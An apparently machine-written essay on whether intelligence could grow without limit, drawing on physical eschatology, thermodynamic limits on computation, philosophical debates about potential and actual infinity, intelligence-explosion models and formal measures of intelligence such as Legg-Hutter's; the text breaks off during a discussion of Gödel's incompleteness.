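# Whether intelligence can grow without limit for an unending time

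## What endless growth of intelligence means, and the physics it depends on

The endless growth of intelligence is the idea that a mind, or a population of minds, could keep becoming more capable past every limit if time never ran out. Philosophers and logicians have asked whether the idea makes sense and what sort of infinity it involves, while physicists have asked whether it is physically possible. The physical question belongs to physical eschatology, the study of the far future of stars, galaxies and the universe as a whole. Ćirković's *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* describes much of that field as a struggle with heat death, a final state in which every difference of temperature has evened out and nothing can do useful work any more. Hermann Helmholtz introduced the idea of heat death in 1854.

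Alexey Turchin, who writes on life extension and the far future, describes two views of the future of a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human. Either it finds a way to survive the end of the universe and performs an infinite amount of computation, or it dies with the universe, some billions of years from now, after a finite amount. If immortality is possible, the AI's main intermediate goal is to outlive the universe; if not, it should achieve as much as it can before it dies. In *How to Survive the End of the Universe*, Turchin adds that people may have to settle the AI's goals soon, and that any way of surviving depends on whether the universe ends in a slow heat death or abruptly, in a Big Rip (expansion tears everything apart) or a Big Crunch (everything collapses together).

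An AI could last forever and still perform only finitely many operations, if it slowed down fast enough. It could also perform infinitely many operations without ever becoming more intelligent.

### Potential and actual infinity

"Infinite" has two senses here, a distinction that goes back to Aristotle. A process is potentially infinite if it can always go one step further, although at any time it has gone through only finitely many steps. An actual infinity is a totality with infinitely many members, all of which exist or count together. *Actual and Potential Infinity* (Linnebo and Shapiro, 2019) quotes Aristotle's description of potential infinity, "there is always another and another to be taken". The standard example is cutting a stick. However many cuts someone has made, another is possible (or so Aristotle assumed), but the stick never has infinitely many cuts in it.

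Linnebo and Shapiro make this exact with the logic of possibility. To call the natural numbers potentially infinite is to hold that, necessarily, every number *could* have a next one, and that it is impossible that every number already *has* one. Someone who believes the numbers are actually infinite denies the second claim. Georg Cantor, who founded modern set theory in the late nineteenth century, went further and argued that a potential infinity "presupposes an actual infinite" if it is to be of any rigorous use. He counted a collection as a finished set if one can think of all its members as existing together without contradiction. Most mathematicians now side with Cantor, but whether an endless future amounts to an actual infinity is still disputed.

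The philosopher Jonathan Lear, whom Linnebo and Shapiro quote, pointed out that no one could go on cutting a line for ever, because the cutter is mortal. On Lear's reading of Aristotle, the line is still potentially infinite, because its structure means there will always be cuts that nobody made. But a mind's growth is itself a process, so if the process stops, the growth ends even if a further step was possible. A potential infinity of thought therefore needs a thinker that lasts, or a succession of thinkers, as well as an endless supply of things to think.

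### Lasting, thinking and growing

Lasting for ever, thinking for ever and growing for ever are separate claims. A mind that performs a million operations in its first year, and in each later year half as many as the year before, will never reach two million in total. After 21 years it has less than one operation left, so it can no longer think, though it still exists for ever.

A mind could also slow down more gradually, performing a million operations in the first year, half a million in the second, a third of a million in the third, and so on. Its total would eventually exceed any finite number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) sets out the proof, which groups the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on into batches of one, two, four, eight and so on. The single term in the first batch exceeds 1/2, the two terms in the second each exceed 1/4, and the four in the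 third each exceed 1/8. Every batch therefore adds more than 1/2, and there are infinitely many batches. The total grows extremely slowly, reaching only about 21 million operations after a billion years. A mind that keeps slowing down can therefore do either a finite or an infinite amount of thinking, depending on how quickly it slows.

Neither mind has to improve. To describe improvement, we can represent a mind's level of ability with a number, where *n* counts the years and *t* is the time on a clock. There are four cases.

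| Level of ability | Sample values | In the long run | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | never changes | persistence |
| 1 − 1/*n* | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | rises for ever, never reaches 1 | endless growth below a ceiling |
| log *n*, or *n* | 1, 2, 3, 4 (for *n*) | passes every finite level, given enough time | unbounded growth |
| 1/(1 − *t*) | 1 at *t* = 0, 10 at *t* = 0.9, 1,000 at *t* = 0.999 | passes every finite level before *t* = 1 | singular growth |

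A mind can improve forever and still stay below a ceiling. If its intelligence after *n* years is 1 − 1/*n*, it improves every year but never reaches 1, and after its thousandth year it stands at 0.999, with almost nothing left to gain. A mind whose intelligence is ln *n* also improves more and more slowly, reaching 10 after about 22,000 years and 100 only after about 10⁴³, but it eventually passes every level. No finite record can prove which kind of growth a mind has, because curves of both kinds fit any such record. An argument for unbounded growth therefore has to be based on the mechanism that produces the growth.

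To say that singular growth "reaches infinity" is shorthand. The expression 1/(1 − *t*) is finite at every moment before *t* = 1 and has no value at *t* = 1, but the curve passes any given finite level before then.

A famous attempt to apply such a curve to the real world concerned population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive at various times since the beginning of the Christian era and fitted them with

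N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. Their idea was that people communicate and form coalitions, so that a larger population grows faster per head. On this curve each doubling takes roughly half of the time that remains. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the consequences: a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The fit was good, with a typical deviation of 7 percent over two thousand years, and the formula went on working for three decades. Then it failed badly. For the start of 2016 it gives about 17 billion people. When the predicted day came, 13 November 2026, the population had passed 8 billion, as Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reported. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs what the model had left out: people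 might choose to have fewer children.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the same mathematics for AI systems that help to build better AI systems. The usual model makes the rate of improvement proportional to a power of current capability, dA/dt = kA^r. With r = 1, growth is exponential and capability is finite at every date. With any r above 1, growth is singular, meaning that capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Von Foerster's equation has this form, with r close to 2. Ord shows that the model leaves out growth between these two cases. If dA/dt = A log A, growth is unbounded and eventually outpaces every exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. Each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), where f(A) is the rate of improvement at level A, and a singularity occurs only if those times add up to a finite total.

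Ord also points out that if the time between one AI system and its successor has a fixed minimum, there is no singularity, however much each system improves on the last. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something will intervene before the predicted date, as it did with population. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) states conditions under which physical limits on heat and communication would rule out a blow-up.

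### What it is that grows

So far "ability" has been a bare number. Several measurable and less measurable things could stand behind it:

- the operations a mind has performed, as a running total;
- its speed, in operations per second;
- its memory, in the amount of information it can hold;
- its knowledge;
- its problem-solving ability, meaning how hard and how varied the problems are that it can handle;
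- the number of minds.

Some of these constrain one another. A mind has to store what it knows, so its knowledge cannot outgrow its memory forever. The total number of operations it has performed can keep growing even if its memory does not. That total also measures subjective time, which is counted in a mind's own moments of thought instead of seconds, so a mind that slows down may not notice. Problem-solving ability is closest to what most people mean by intelligence, but it is by far the hardest of these to measure.

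Ord gives a good example of how a research labour force could grow towards infinity without any worker becoming more intelligent. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, AI systems do research as well as a human researcher, and what improves is their computational efficiency, the amount of work they get out of a given set of chips. The supply of research labour is the computing power multiplied by the efficiency, so doubling the efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, who then look for further gains. This loop slows because researchers duplicate one another's work and good ideas get harder to find. If these drags are weak enough, the equation has a singularity, meaning that the labour force approaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and notes that it doesn't model the growth of intelligence itself.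 It may still be useful as a lower bound, since the systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent.

### The price of erasing a bit

Any thinking that physics can describe runs on matter, uses energy and gives off heat. The basic unit of information is the bit, which specifies one of two states, such as whether a switch is on or off. Entropy measures how uncertain the exact state of a system is. For a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it equals k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joule per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

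Suppose a computer now erases the bit by setting it to 0, whatever it was before. The bit's entropy drops to zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy equal to the heat they absorb divided by T. The erasure therefore releases a heat Q of at least

Q = kT ln 2

This is the Landauer bound, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer; *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) derives it in this form. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the bound is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joule per bit (*Dissipative Learning*, 2026). At this minimum, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Experimenters have tested the bound in the laboratory, but Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues point out in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) that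 practical erasure still releases much more heat than the minimum.

For the far future, the important variable in the formula is temperature, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to it. A computer at 3 kelvin could in principle erase a hundred times as many bits with the same energy as one at 300 kelvin. If its surroundings kept cooling towards absolute zero, a fixed store of energy would set no upper limit on the number of bits it could erase, but there would be a limit if the cooling stopped above absolute zero. The bound applies only to erasure, so reversible computation, in which each step can be undone and nothing is erased, avoids it in principle.

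### Expansion, dark energy and the event horizon

As the universe expands, galaxies move farther apart and the radiation that fills space stretches and cools. The cooling helps a computer that can wait, up to a point, but expansion also carries matter and energy out of reach, and it is speeding up. Whatever causes this acceleration is called dark energy. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, a form of dark energy whose density never changes. If the expansion keeps accelerating in this way for ever, it creates an event horizon, a distance beyond which nothing sent from now on can ever reach us, even at the speed of light. A civilisation can never collect energy from beyond that horizon or hear from minds there.

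The standard model of cosmology assumes a cosmological constant, but recent surveys have cast some doubt on this assumption. A catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars suggests that dark energy changes over time, according to Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory either. DESI, a large project to map the galaxies, has also found signs of changing dark energy, but they appear when researchers combine several datasets, and a 2026 result has moved part of the evidence back towards a constant, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026).

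Most cosmologists still expect the universe to expand forever. The new data have reopened a remote possibility, mentioned by Schilling (2026) in *Dark energy could be fading*, that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe will collapse in a Big Crunch. Time would then end, at least for anything inside the universe, and a mind could think infinitely many thoughts only by fitting them all in before the end.

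## An endless succession of minds: always finite, or infinite in all?

Suppose a mind builds a larger and more capable one, which does the same a century later, and so on without end. After a thousand years there will have been about ten minds, and after a million years about ten thousand. The number is finite at every date, but if the minds are numbered in order, every whole number will eventually be used, and there are infinitely many whole numbers. How many minds will there be in all?

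Philosophers have argued over this kind of question for decades, mostly for theological reasons. The kalām cosmological argument holds that the universe had a beginning and therefore a cause, namely God. William Lane Craig, its best-known defender, argues that the past must have had a beginning because an actual infinity of things cannot exist, and a past without a beginning would contain an actual infinity of events. If he is right about infinity, and if an endless succession of minds would also be an actual infinity, then no such succession is possible.

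### Hilbert's Hotel and the two angels

Craig's main evidence is Hilbert's Hotel, a thought experiment named after the mathematician David Hilbert. The hotel has infinitely many rooms, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a guest in each. It is full, but it can still take another guest, because everyone can move up one room and leave room 1 free. If each guest moves to the room with double their current number, all the odd-numbered rooms become free, and infinitely many newcomers can check in. Departures are stranger, because infinitely many guests can leave and the number remaining depends on which ones go. If everyone in room 4 and above leaves, three guests remain, but if everyone in the odd-numbered rooms leaves instead, infinitely many remain.

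Craig concludes that such a hotel could not exist because it would be infinite. But the number of guests who stay depends on which guests leave, not only on how many, as Malpass and Morriston (2020) reply in *Endless and Infinite*. Once someone specifies who leaves, there is exactly one answer and no contradiction. Some people, though not all, still feel that a real hotel could not be like this.

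Wes Morriston thinks the hotel proves too much, if it proves anything. In *Beginningless Past, Endless Future, and the Actual Infinite* (2010), he imagines God decreeing that two angels, Gabriel and Uriel, will take turns praising him for a minute each, forever. Gabriel will say the odd-numbered praises and Uriel the even-numbered ones, and the decree guarantees that every one of them will be said. Morriston thinks the only sensible answer to how many praises they will say is infinitely many.

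All the puzzles of the hotel then arise here too. God could have told the angels to pause after each pair of praises so that a third angel, Raphael, could add infinitely many more. He could have stopped them after the fourth praise, which would have prevented infinitely many praises and left four. Or he could have silenced only Gabriel, which would have prevented infinitely many and left infinitely many. If such results rule out an endless past, they also rule out an endless future. But almost everyone thinks an endless future is possible, including Craig, who believes in everlasting life.

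### What will happen and what will have happened

Craig (2010), in *Taking Tense Seriously in Differentiating Past and Future*, accepts the answer "infinitely many" as long as it means potentially infinitely many. He holds that time really passes, and that what has happened belongs to the actual world, even if it is over, while what has not yet happened does not. The only actual praises are therefore those the angels have already said, and their number grows without limit but is always finite. Craig compares this to a finite universe that expands forever without reaching an infinite volume. Asked how many praises are in the series of future praises, he answers "None", because he thinks there is no such series.

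Cohen, in *Endless Future*, argues that "None" cannot mean zero, because the angels will go on praising. Suppose instead that God decrees four more praises from each of the two angels. Eight praises will follow, and eight is their number now, although none of them has happened. Things that are not yet actual can therefore have a number. To resist this conclusion for the endless case alone, Craig would need a principle that only actual things can be *infinite* in number. Cohen finds no argument for it in Craig's work and cannot think of one. Saying that future events do not exist does not help either. Craig is a presentist, who thinks only the present exists, so on his view past events do not exist, yet he still counts them.

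In *Cohen on the Kalam Cosmological Argument* (2016), Jacobus Erasmus defends Craig without the special principle. He allows that events that have not happened can have a number, but denies that an actually infinite number of them will ever occur. In his view, even God can predetermine at most a potentially infinite series.

The phrase "will never occur" is ambiguous, however, and Malpass and Morriston build their case on an ambiguity of this kind in Craig. They describe an endless future with two functions, which are easy to restate for minds. Let A(*x*) be the minds that have existed by generation *x*, and B(*x*) the minds still to come:

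A(5) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

B(5) = {6, 7, 8, ...}

A(*x*) is finite for every *x* and grows forever, as Craig says a potential infinity should, while B(*x*) is infinite for every *x* and never grows. When Craig calls the number of future events finite but always increasing, he is describing A(*x*), the number of events that *will have* happened. But the question was how many events *will* happen, which is B(*x*). Malpass and Morriston point out that the number of presidential inaugurations still to come cannot go up as time passes.

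Malpass (2021), in *All the time in the world*, uses an example that Fred Dretske published in 1965. A man named George starts counting, one number per second, and never stops. He will reach every number, so he will count infinitely many, but he will never say "infinity" and never finish. Malpass argues that it doesn't follow that George will at some time have counted them all, even though anyone who will eat an apple will at some time have eaten it. He supports this with a case that involves no infinity. Suppose time has a last moment, and consider the sentence "This is the end of time". Before that moment it is correct to say that the sentence will be true, but it is never correct to say that it *has been* true, because nothing comes afterwards. The step from "will" to "will have" requires a later moment, and there is no moment after all of George's counting.

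Dagher (2022), in *Properties, Collections, and the Successive Addition Argument*, shows that the change of tense cannot fully account for the distinction. For every number, it is also true that George *will have* counted it. If Malpass can infer "George will count infinitely many" from "George will count each number", then the same reasoning leads from "George will have counted each number" to "George will have counted infinitely many", which Malpass denies. Dagher explains that Malpass has shown that each member of an infinite collection of numbers will be counted, while Craig's claim was about the collection itself, that adding one thing at a time never forms an infinite one.

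Dagher seems right about the tenses. The order of "every" and "some" matters here. For every mind there is some date by which it exists, but there is no date by which every mind exists. Both sides can accept both statements. *Completing Infinite Successive Additions in Relativistic Structures* lists Dretske, Craig, Morriston and Malpass among those who agree that an infinite series with a first step can never be complete if each step takes the same finite time. On Dagher's reading, there are still infinitely many numbers that George will count. "Infinitely many" is therefore a good answer to how many minds there will be, as long as it isn't taken to mean that infinitely many will have existed by some date.

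### Whether an infinite crowd could result

Someone convinced that Hilbert's Hotel is impossible can still accept the succession of minds, because the number of minds is finite at every date. Malpass considers a person who drops marbles into a jar one at a time forever. Infinitely many marbles will go in, but the jar always holds a finite number. He adds that if only the present exists, time is like a jar with a hole in the bottom, since past events do not pile up anywhere.

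If every mind in an endless succession is immortal, the living population grows without limit. If each mind instead lives for a thousand years and a new one appears every century, about ten are alive at any time, even though the succession contains infinitely many in total.

The philosopher Andrew Loke, whom Malpass and Morriston discuss, uses the same fact to separate the past from the future. A builder who had added rooms at regular intervals throughout a beginningless past would by now have built Hilbert's Hotel, while a builder who starts today never will. Cohen objects that an all-powerful God could create today every room that the second builder will ever build, which would make an infinite hotel. Craig (2020), in *Dialogue with Alex Malpass*, replies that this confuses "each" with "all", because God may be able to create any one of the future rooms now without being able to create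 all of them together. Erasmus gives the example of a tree and a boat that someone will later make from its wood. Either could exist today, but not both. The same would apply to minds if each one were built from the dismantled parts of the one before.

The reply works, but it deprives Loke of his proof that the past had a beginning. Malpass and Morriston argue that if "each" does not imply "all" for rooms that God creates at once, then it does not imply "all" for rooms that he creates one by one in an endless past. God could have made a room at any given past time without being able to make one at every past time. This does not affect the succession of minds, which has a first member and never needs all its members to exist together.

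The succession is also consistent with causal finitism, Alexander Pruss's view that, necessarily, each item has only finitely many causal antecedents. Pruss objects to infinite collections of causes, not to infinity in general. The thousandth mind has 999 ancestors, and every later mind also has a finite number, however long the succession continues. Craig himself cites Pruss's argument as one that rules out an endless chain of past causes but not an endless chain of future effects.

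Zarepour (2021), in *On the Varieties of Finitism*, distinguishes four senses in which an actual infinity might exist, and criticizes both sides of the dispute. He thinks Hilbert's Hotel is too weak to rule out an infinite past, but that even a sound argument of that type against an infinite past would not automatically work against an infinite future. Both sides therefore seem to allow an endless succession of minds, but they disagree about whether to call it infinite.

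### What "there could always be another" commits one to

God has guaranteed every one of the angels' praises, but nobody has guaranteed that the five-hundredth mind will build a successor. If there is as yet no fact about whether it will, there is also no fact about how many minds there will be, and Morriston allows that the number of future events could then be indefinite. In *Must Metaphysical Time Have a Beginning?*, he accordingly claims that an endless future is an actual infinity *if* there is a complete body of truth about it. If there is not, one can still say that every mind *could* have a successor.

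Linnebo and Shapiro work out the logic of that weaker statement. Think of a process as a collection of possible stages, each of which contains everything produced so far. Minds can die, so here a stage has to contain all the minds that have ever existed by then, and not only the living. Write □ for "at every stage that can be reached from here", ◇ for "at some stage that can be reached from here", and S(*m*, *n*) for "mind *m* built mind *n*". As with the natural numbers, potential infinity then consists of two claims, that necessarily every mind could have a successor and that it is impossible for every mind already to have one:

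□ for every *m*, ◇ there is an *n* such that S(*m*, *n*)

not ◇ (for every *m* there is an *n* such that S(*m*, *n*))

A simple model shows that a succession of minds can be endless even if the number of minds is finite at every stage. Let the stages be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, where each number stands for a mind. The newest mind at each stage has no successor yet, but it has one at the next stage.

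A further step can be possible yet never happen, as with Lear's mortal cutter. An endless succession therefore also requires that somebody takes the next step at each stage.

Linnebo and Shapiro show that someone who treats infinity as merely potential can keep ordinary logic, including the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. Several twentieth-century mathematicians who held this view gave up some of that logic, but the view requires this only when combined with a further choice. Linnebo and Shapiro translate "there is" as "there could be" (◇ there is) and "for every" as "necessarily for every" (□ for every). With these translations, exactly the same inferences are valid as in classical first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", provided that two conditions hold.

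- **Stability.** The basic facts about things must never change once the things exist. "Mind 5 built mind 6" meets this condition, but "mind 5 is alive" does not.
- **Convergence.** If the process can continue in two ways, it must be possible to combine the results later. Someone who has two lines to bisect can start with either and do the other afterwards.

Numbers easily meet the second condition, convergence, but minds may not, because two designs could need the same scarce material, so that building one rules out the other forever. Brauer, in *The Modal Logic of Potential Infinity*, calls such possibilities branching and shows that they require a weaker modal logic, S4, in place of the S4.2 that Linnebo and Shapiro use. Their proof that classical logic survives does not carry over to S4. Within a single course of history, however, the later of any two stages contains the earlier, so convergence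 holds automatically.

The further choice concerns truths about the process as a whole. Linnebo and Shapiro call those who accept such truths without reservation liberal potentialists. One of their examples is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A liberal potentialist holds that the conjecture is either true or false, although nobody will ever finish producing the numbers it is about. This view keeps classical logic, so it also implies that either some mind in the succession will solve a given problem or none ever will.

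A strict potentialist holds that every truth must be made true by something at some stage of the process. If the ninetieth mind solves the problem, its success makes it true that some mind does. But if no mind ever solves it, no stage contains all the failures. A strict potentialist can therefore accept "no mind ever will" only if something at a finite stage already guarantees it, such as a design flaw that every mind must copy. Until a mind succeeds or something guarantees failure, a strict potentialist will not assert that either some mind will solve the problem or none will. The resulting logic is intuitionistic logic, which does without the law of excluded middle.

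This bears on whether the question of endless growth in intelligence has a definite answer. A liberal potentialist holds that the claim "for every level of intelligence, some mind will exceed it" is either true or false of a given endless succession, whereas a strict potentialist holds that it may be neither until how minds build their successors settles it. On the strict view, then, a claim of unbounded growth here too needs a mechanism to support it.

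Linnebo and Shapiro consider the objection that the liberal view is just belief in actual infinity under another name. They answer that the two views give mathematical statements different meanings and support different principles of higher-order logic, which covers collections or properties as well as single things. Dagher identified a similar difference in the dispute with Malpass. Craig and Morriston can agree about every individual mind and every date, but they disagree about whether the minds form a totality with a number of its own even though there is no date by which all of them have existed.

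### The population by date and in total

An endless succession of minds is therefore coherent, whether or not we call its total infinite. This leaves open whether a mind can knowingly build a better one, and whether the universe has room for them all.

After *n* generations there have been *n* minds, so the total is finite at every date. It still has no upper bound, because it eventually exceeds any finite number, such as a trillion.

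No mind in the succession has to be infinite. If the *n*th mind has intelligence *n*, then for every level there is a mind above it, but no single mind is above every level. Similarly, there are infinitely many whole numbers, and each is finite.

The case as described leaves open whether intelligence grows without bound. If "larger" means that each mind has more memory than the one before, memory must eventually exceed any finite limit, because it comes in whole bits and so grows by at least one bit each time. Intelligence may have no smallest step, so it could follow the curve 1 − 1/*n* and stay below a ceiling while the number of minds and their memory grow without bound.

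Suppose that intelligence passes every level, with the *n*th mind at level *n*. Exactly a thousand minds then fall below level 1,001. After a million generations they make up 0.1 percent of all the minds so far, and after a billion generations one in a million. More generally, if only K minds ever fall below some level, their share among the first N minds is at most K/N, which tends to zero as N grows. The thousand minds' share never reaches zero, because they always remain part of the total.

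The result requires that only finitely many minds fall below the level. If every new mind also builds nine simple assistants that never improve, infinitely many minds will fall below the level, and about 90 percent of all minds will always be assistants. The most capable mind can still pass every level, but most minds will never improve.

When infinitely many minds are above a given level of capability and infinitely many are below it, the share in each group depends on the order in which they are counted. We can call the capable minds C1, C2, C3 and so on, and the simple ones S1, S2, S3 and so on. Each of the following lists contains every mind exactly once.

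| Order of counting | How the list begins | Share of capable minds in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| one capable, one simple | C1, S1, C2, S2, C3, S3 | 1/2 |
| one capable, two simple | C1, S1, S2, C2, S3, S4 | 1/3 |
| simple minds only in places 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | S1, S2, C1, S3, C2, C3 | 1 |

Only 20 of the first million minds in the last list are simple, although the list includes every simple mind. This is possible because neither the simple minds nor the others ever run out, so the list can draw from either kind as often as one likes and leave the rest for later. Similarly, when every guest in Hilbert's Hotel moves to the room with double their old room number, the guests go from filling every room to filling every second one, though nobody has left.

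If only K minds ever fall below a given level of intelligence, their share of an endless list approaches zero in any order, because they can make up at most K of the first N minds. If infinitely many fall below it, a statement such as "most of the minds that will ever exist are highly intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses an order. Order of birth is a natural choice, since it gives the share that a census of all minds so far would approach. Counting outwards from some point in space could give a different share for the same minds.

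The result of a census also depends on whether it counts all minds ever born or only those alive at the time. Suppose that each century brings one capable mind that lives forever and nine simple ones that live for a hundred years. Capable minds always make up 10 percent of all minds ever born, but after a thousand centuries they make up about 99 percent of those alive.

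## Hutter's chess world: does intelligence have a maximum?

In the example of an endless succession, the *n*th mind had intelligence *n*, which assumes that there is a level of intelligence for every whole number. Whether there is depends partly on what problems there are to solve. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines worlds simple enough to give a clear answer. In the simplest one, everybody only plays tic-tac-toe. Perfect strategies exist and are easy to learn, and nobody in that world can behave more intelligently than by following one.

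A world whose only task is chess also has a perfect strategy, but it is far harder to find. The rules bring every game to an end, so one could work backwards from the final positions, each of which is a win, a loss or a draw. A position one move earlier is a win for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and otherwise a draw. Repeating this step back to the opening gives the best move in every position. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. So in practice, chess players could keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it.

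Suppose the perfect chess player has intelligence I = 1 and the best program at time *t* has intelligence *t*, for any *t* below 1. The best program's score then rises steadily toward 1. Measuring intelligence by 1/(1 − I) instead changes that score to 1/(1 − *t*). This is singular growth, since the score goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1, but the programs play exactly the same games. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which the perfect player is a thousand times as intelligent as a program at 0.001, rather than infinitely more intelligent.

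The trick also works in reverse, since replacing *n* with 1 − 1/*n* turns an unbounded quantity into one that stays below 1. A curve by itself therefore cannot show whether intelligence has a maximum. It helps to ask how many improvements are possible, because the choice of scale doesn't affect whether they run out. Chess has finitely many positions, so there are finitely many strategies that assign one move to each position. A player who keeps switching to a better strategy must eventually run out of them.

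The real world is much richer than chess, and Hutter allows that its richness may be unlimited. If it is, intelligence might be unbounded too, though he does not think this follows automatically.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

If two programs give the same answer to every question, Hutter doubts that the quicker one is more intelligent. Two perfect chess players can differ only in their speed and the information they have.

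Hutter imagines software minds living in a virtual world whose computing power keeps growing. If the extra power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, they notice nothing, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If the power goes into creating more minds, each one is still as limited as before. The society as a whole may become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no guarantee that this continues at every size. If the power speeds up one mind alone, that mind can think longer about each thing it observes and should make better decisions. But it also receives less new information per thought, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from limited information.

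Speed matters less when time is endless. A slow mind will eventually solve any problem that a fast one with the same program and memory can solve, as long as the problem has no deadline. It will still lose to the fast one in any timed contest.

### A score for every possible world

Hutter has a further reason to suspect a maximum. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this definition into a formula. After each action the agent takes, the environment responds with an observation and a reward. The rewards can never add up to more than 1. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

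There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, using Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight:

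Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

This score always lies between 0 and 1. No V exceeds 1, so the score cannot exceed 1 if the weights add up to at most 1. They do, because the programs follow a format in which no program is the beginning of another. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2^(−*n*). At most one program can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

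AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, weighted as in the formula, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. At each turn it considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K in general. Real agents could at best get closer to its score, like players in the chess world.

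However, this ceiling comes from the weights. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits adds less than 10⁻³⁰ to the score, even for an agent that masters it completely. If an agent mastered one harder environment every century forever, the number it had mastered would grow without limit, but its score would stay below 1. In chess the improvements run out, but the Legg-Hutter formula doesn't imply that they do in general. Hutter notes that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score could decide which survives.

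The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter base them on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. K also depends on the choice of reference computer. Changing the computer alters each K by at most some constant *c*, but this can multiply or divide a weight by as much as 2^*c*. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of computer. AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only relative to a particular computer. Samuel Alexander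 (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares two agents without a score, by holding an election in which the environments vote.

### A test with no top mark

Bill Hibbard's more basic complaint is that most of the score under the formula comes from easy environments, whereas we judge people by the hardest things they can do. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, he proposes a test based on a guessing game. In each round, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the digits match. It has learned to predict the evader if it wins every round from some point on.

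In one version of the test, the players are finite-state machines, which have a fixed, finite number of internal states. The predictor's intelligence is the largest *m* for which it learns to predict every evader with at most *m* states.

Every such predictor has a finite level, because an evader can beat it by running a copy of it and playing the opposite of its next guess. This evader needs only one more state than the predictor, so a predictor with *k* states can never get past level *k*. But there is no highest level, because for any *m* one can build a predictor that reaches level *m*. This predictor keeps a list of all evaders with up to *m* states and guesses according to the first one that fits the game so far. Each wrong guess rules out at least one evader on the list, so the wrong guesses eventually stop. For ten states, the list has 20²⁰ entries, or about 10²⁶.

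A predictor whose memory can grow needs only one short program to pass every level. The program works through an endless list of all finite-state evaders, again following the first one that fits. The evader it is playing is somewhere on the list, and each entry before it can cause at most one wrong prediction. On this measure, unbounded growth requires only more and more memory.

In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) study versions of the test that rank evaders by how fast their running time grows. They note that for any predictor it is easy to make another that learns every evader the first one learns and at least one more. They use the game as a stand-in for general intelligence because it has no upper limit, though they concede that a system could be good at the game and poor at everything else. Learning one more evader may also be a trivial gain. Hibbard's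 levels go up forever partly because he numbered the evaders that way, so his test does not show whether the levels mark equal gains in intelligence.

### The supply of problems

A better reason to expect no maximum is that mathematics is inexhaustible. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a result about any set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a program can list. He showed how to construct a formula that amounts to the statement that those axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber (2009) writes in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that either the formula is true but unprovable or mathematics itself is flawed. If the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, they also cannot prove their own consistency.

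A mathematician who trusts a set of axioms can add their consistency as another axiom. The new theory is stronger but still cannot prove its own consistency, so the mathematician can repeat the step forever. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) builds an endless series of theories this way, starting from the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It then describes another theory, which proves that all the theories in the series are consistent together and is stronger than each of them.

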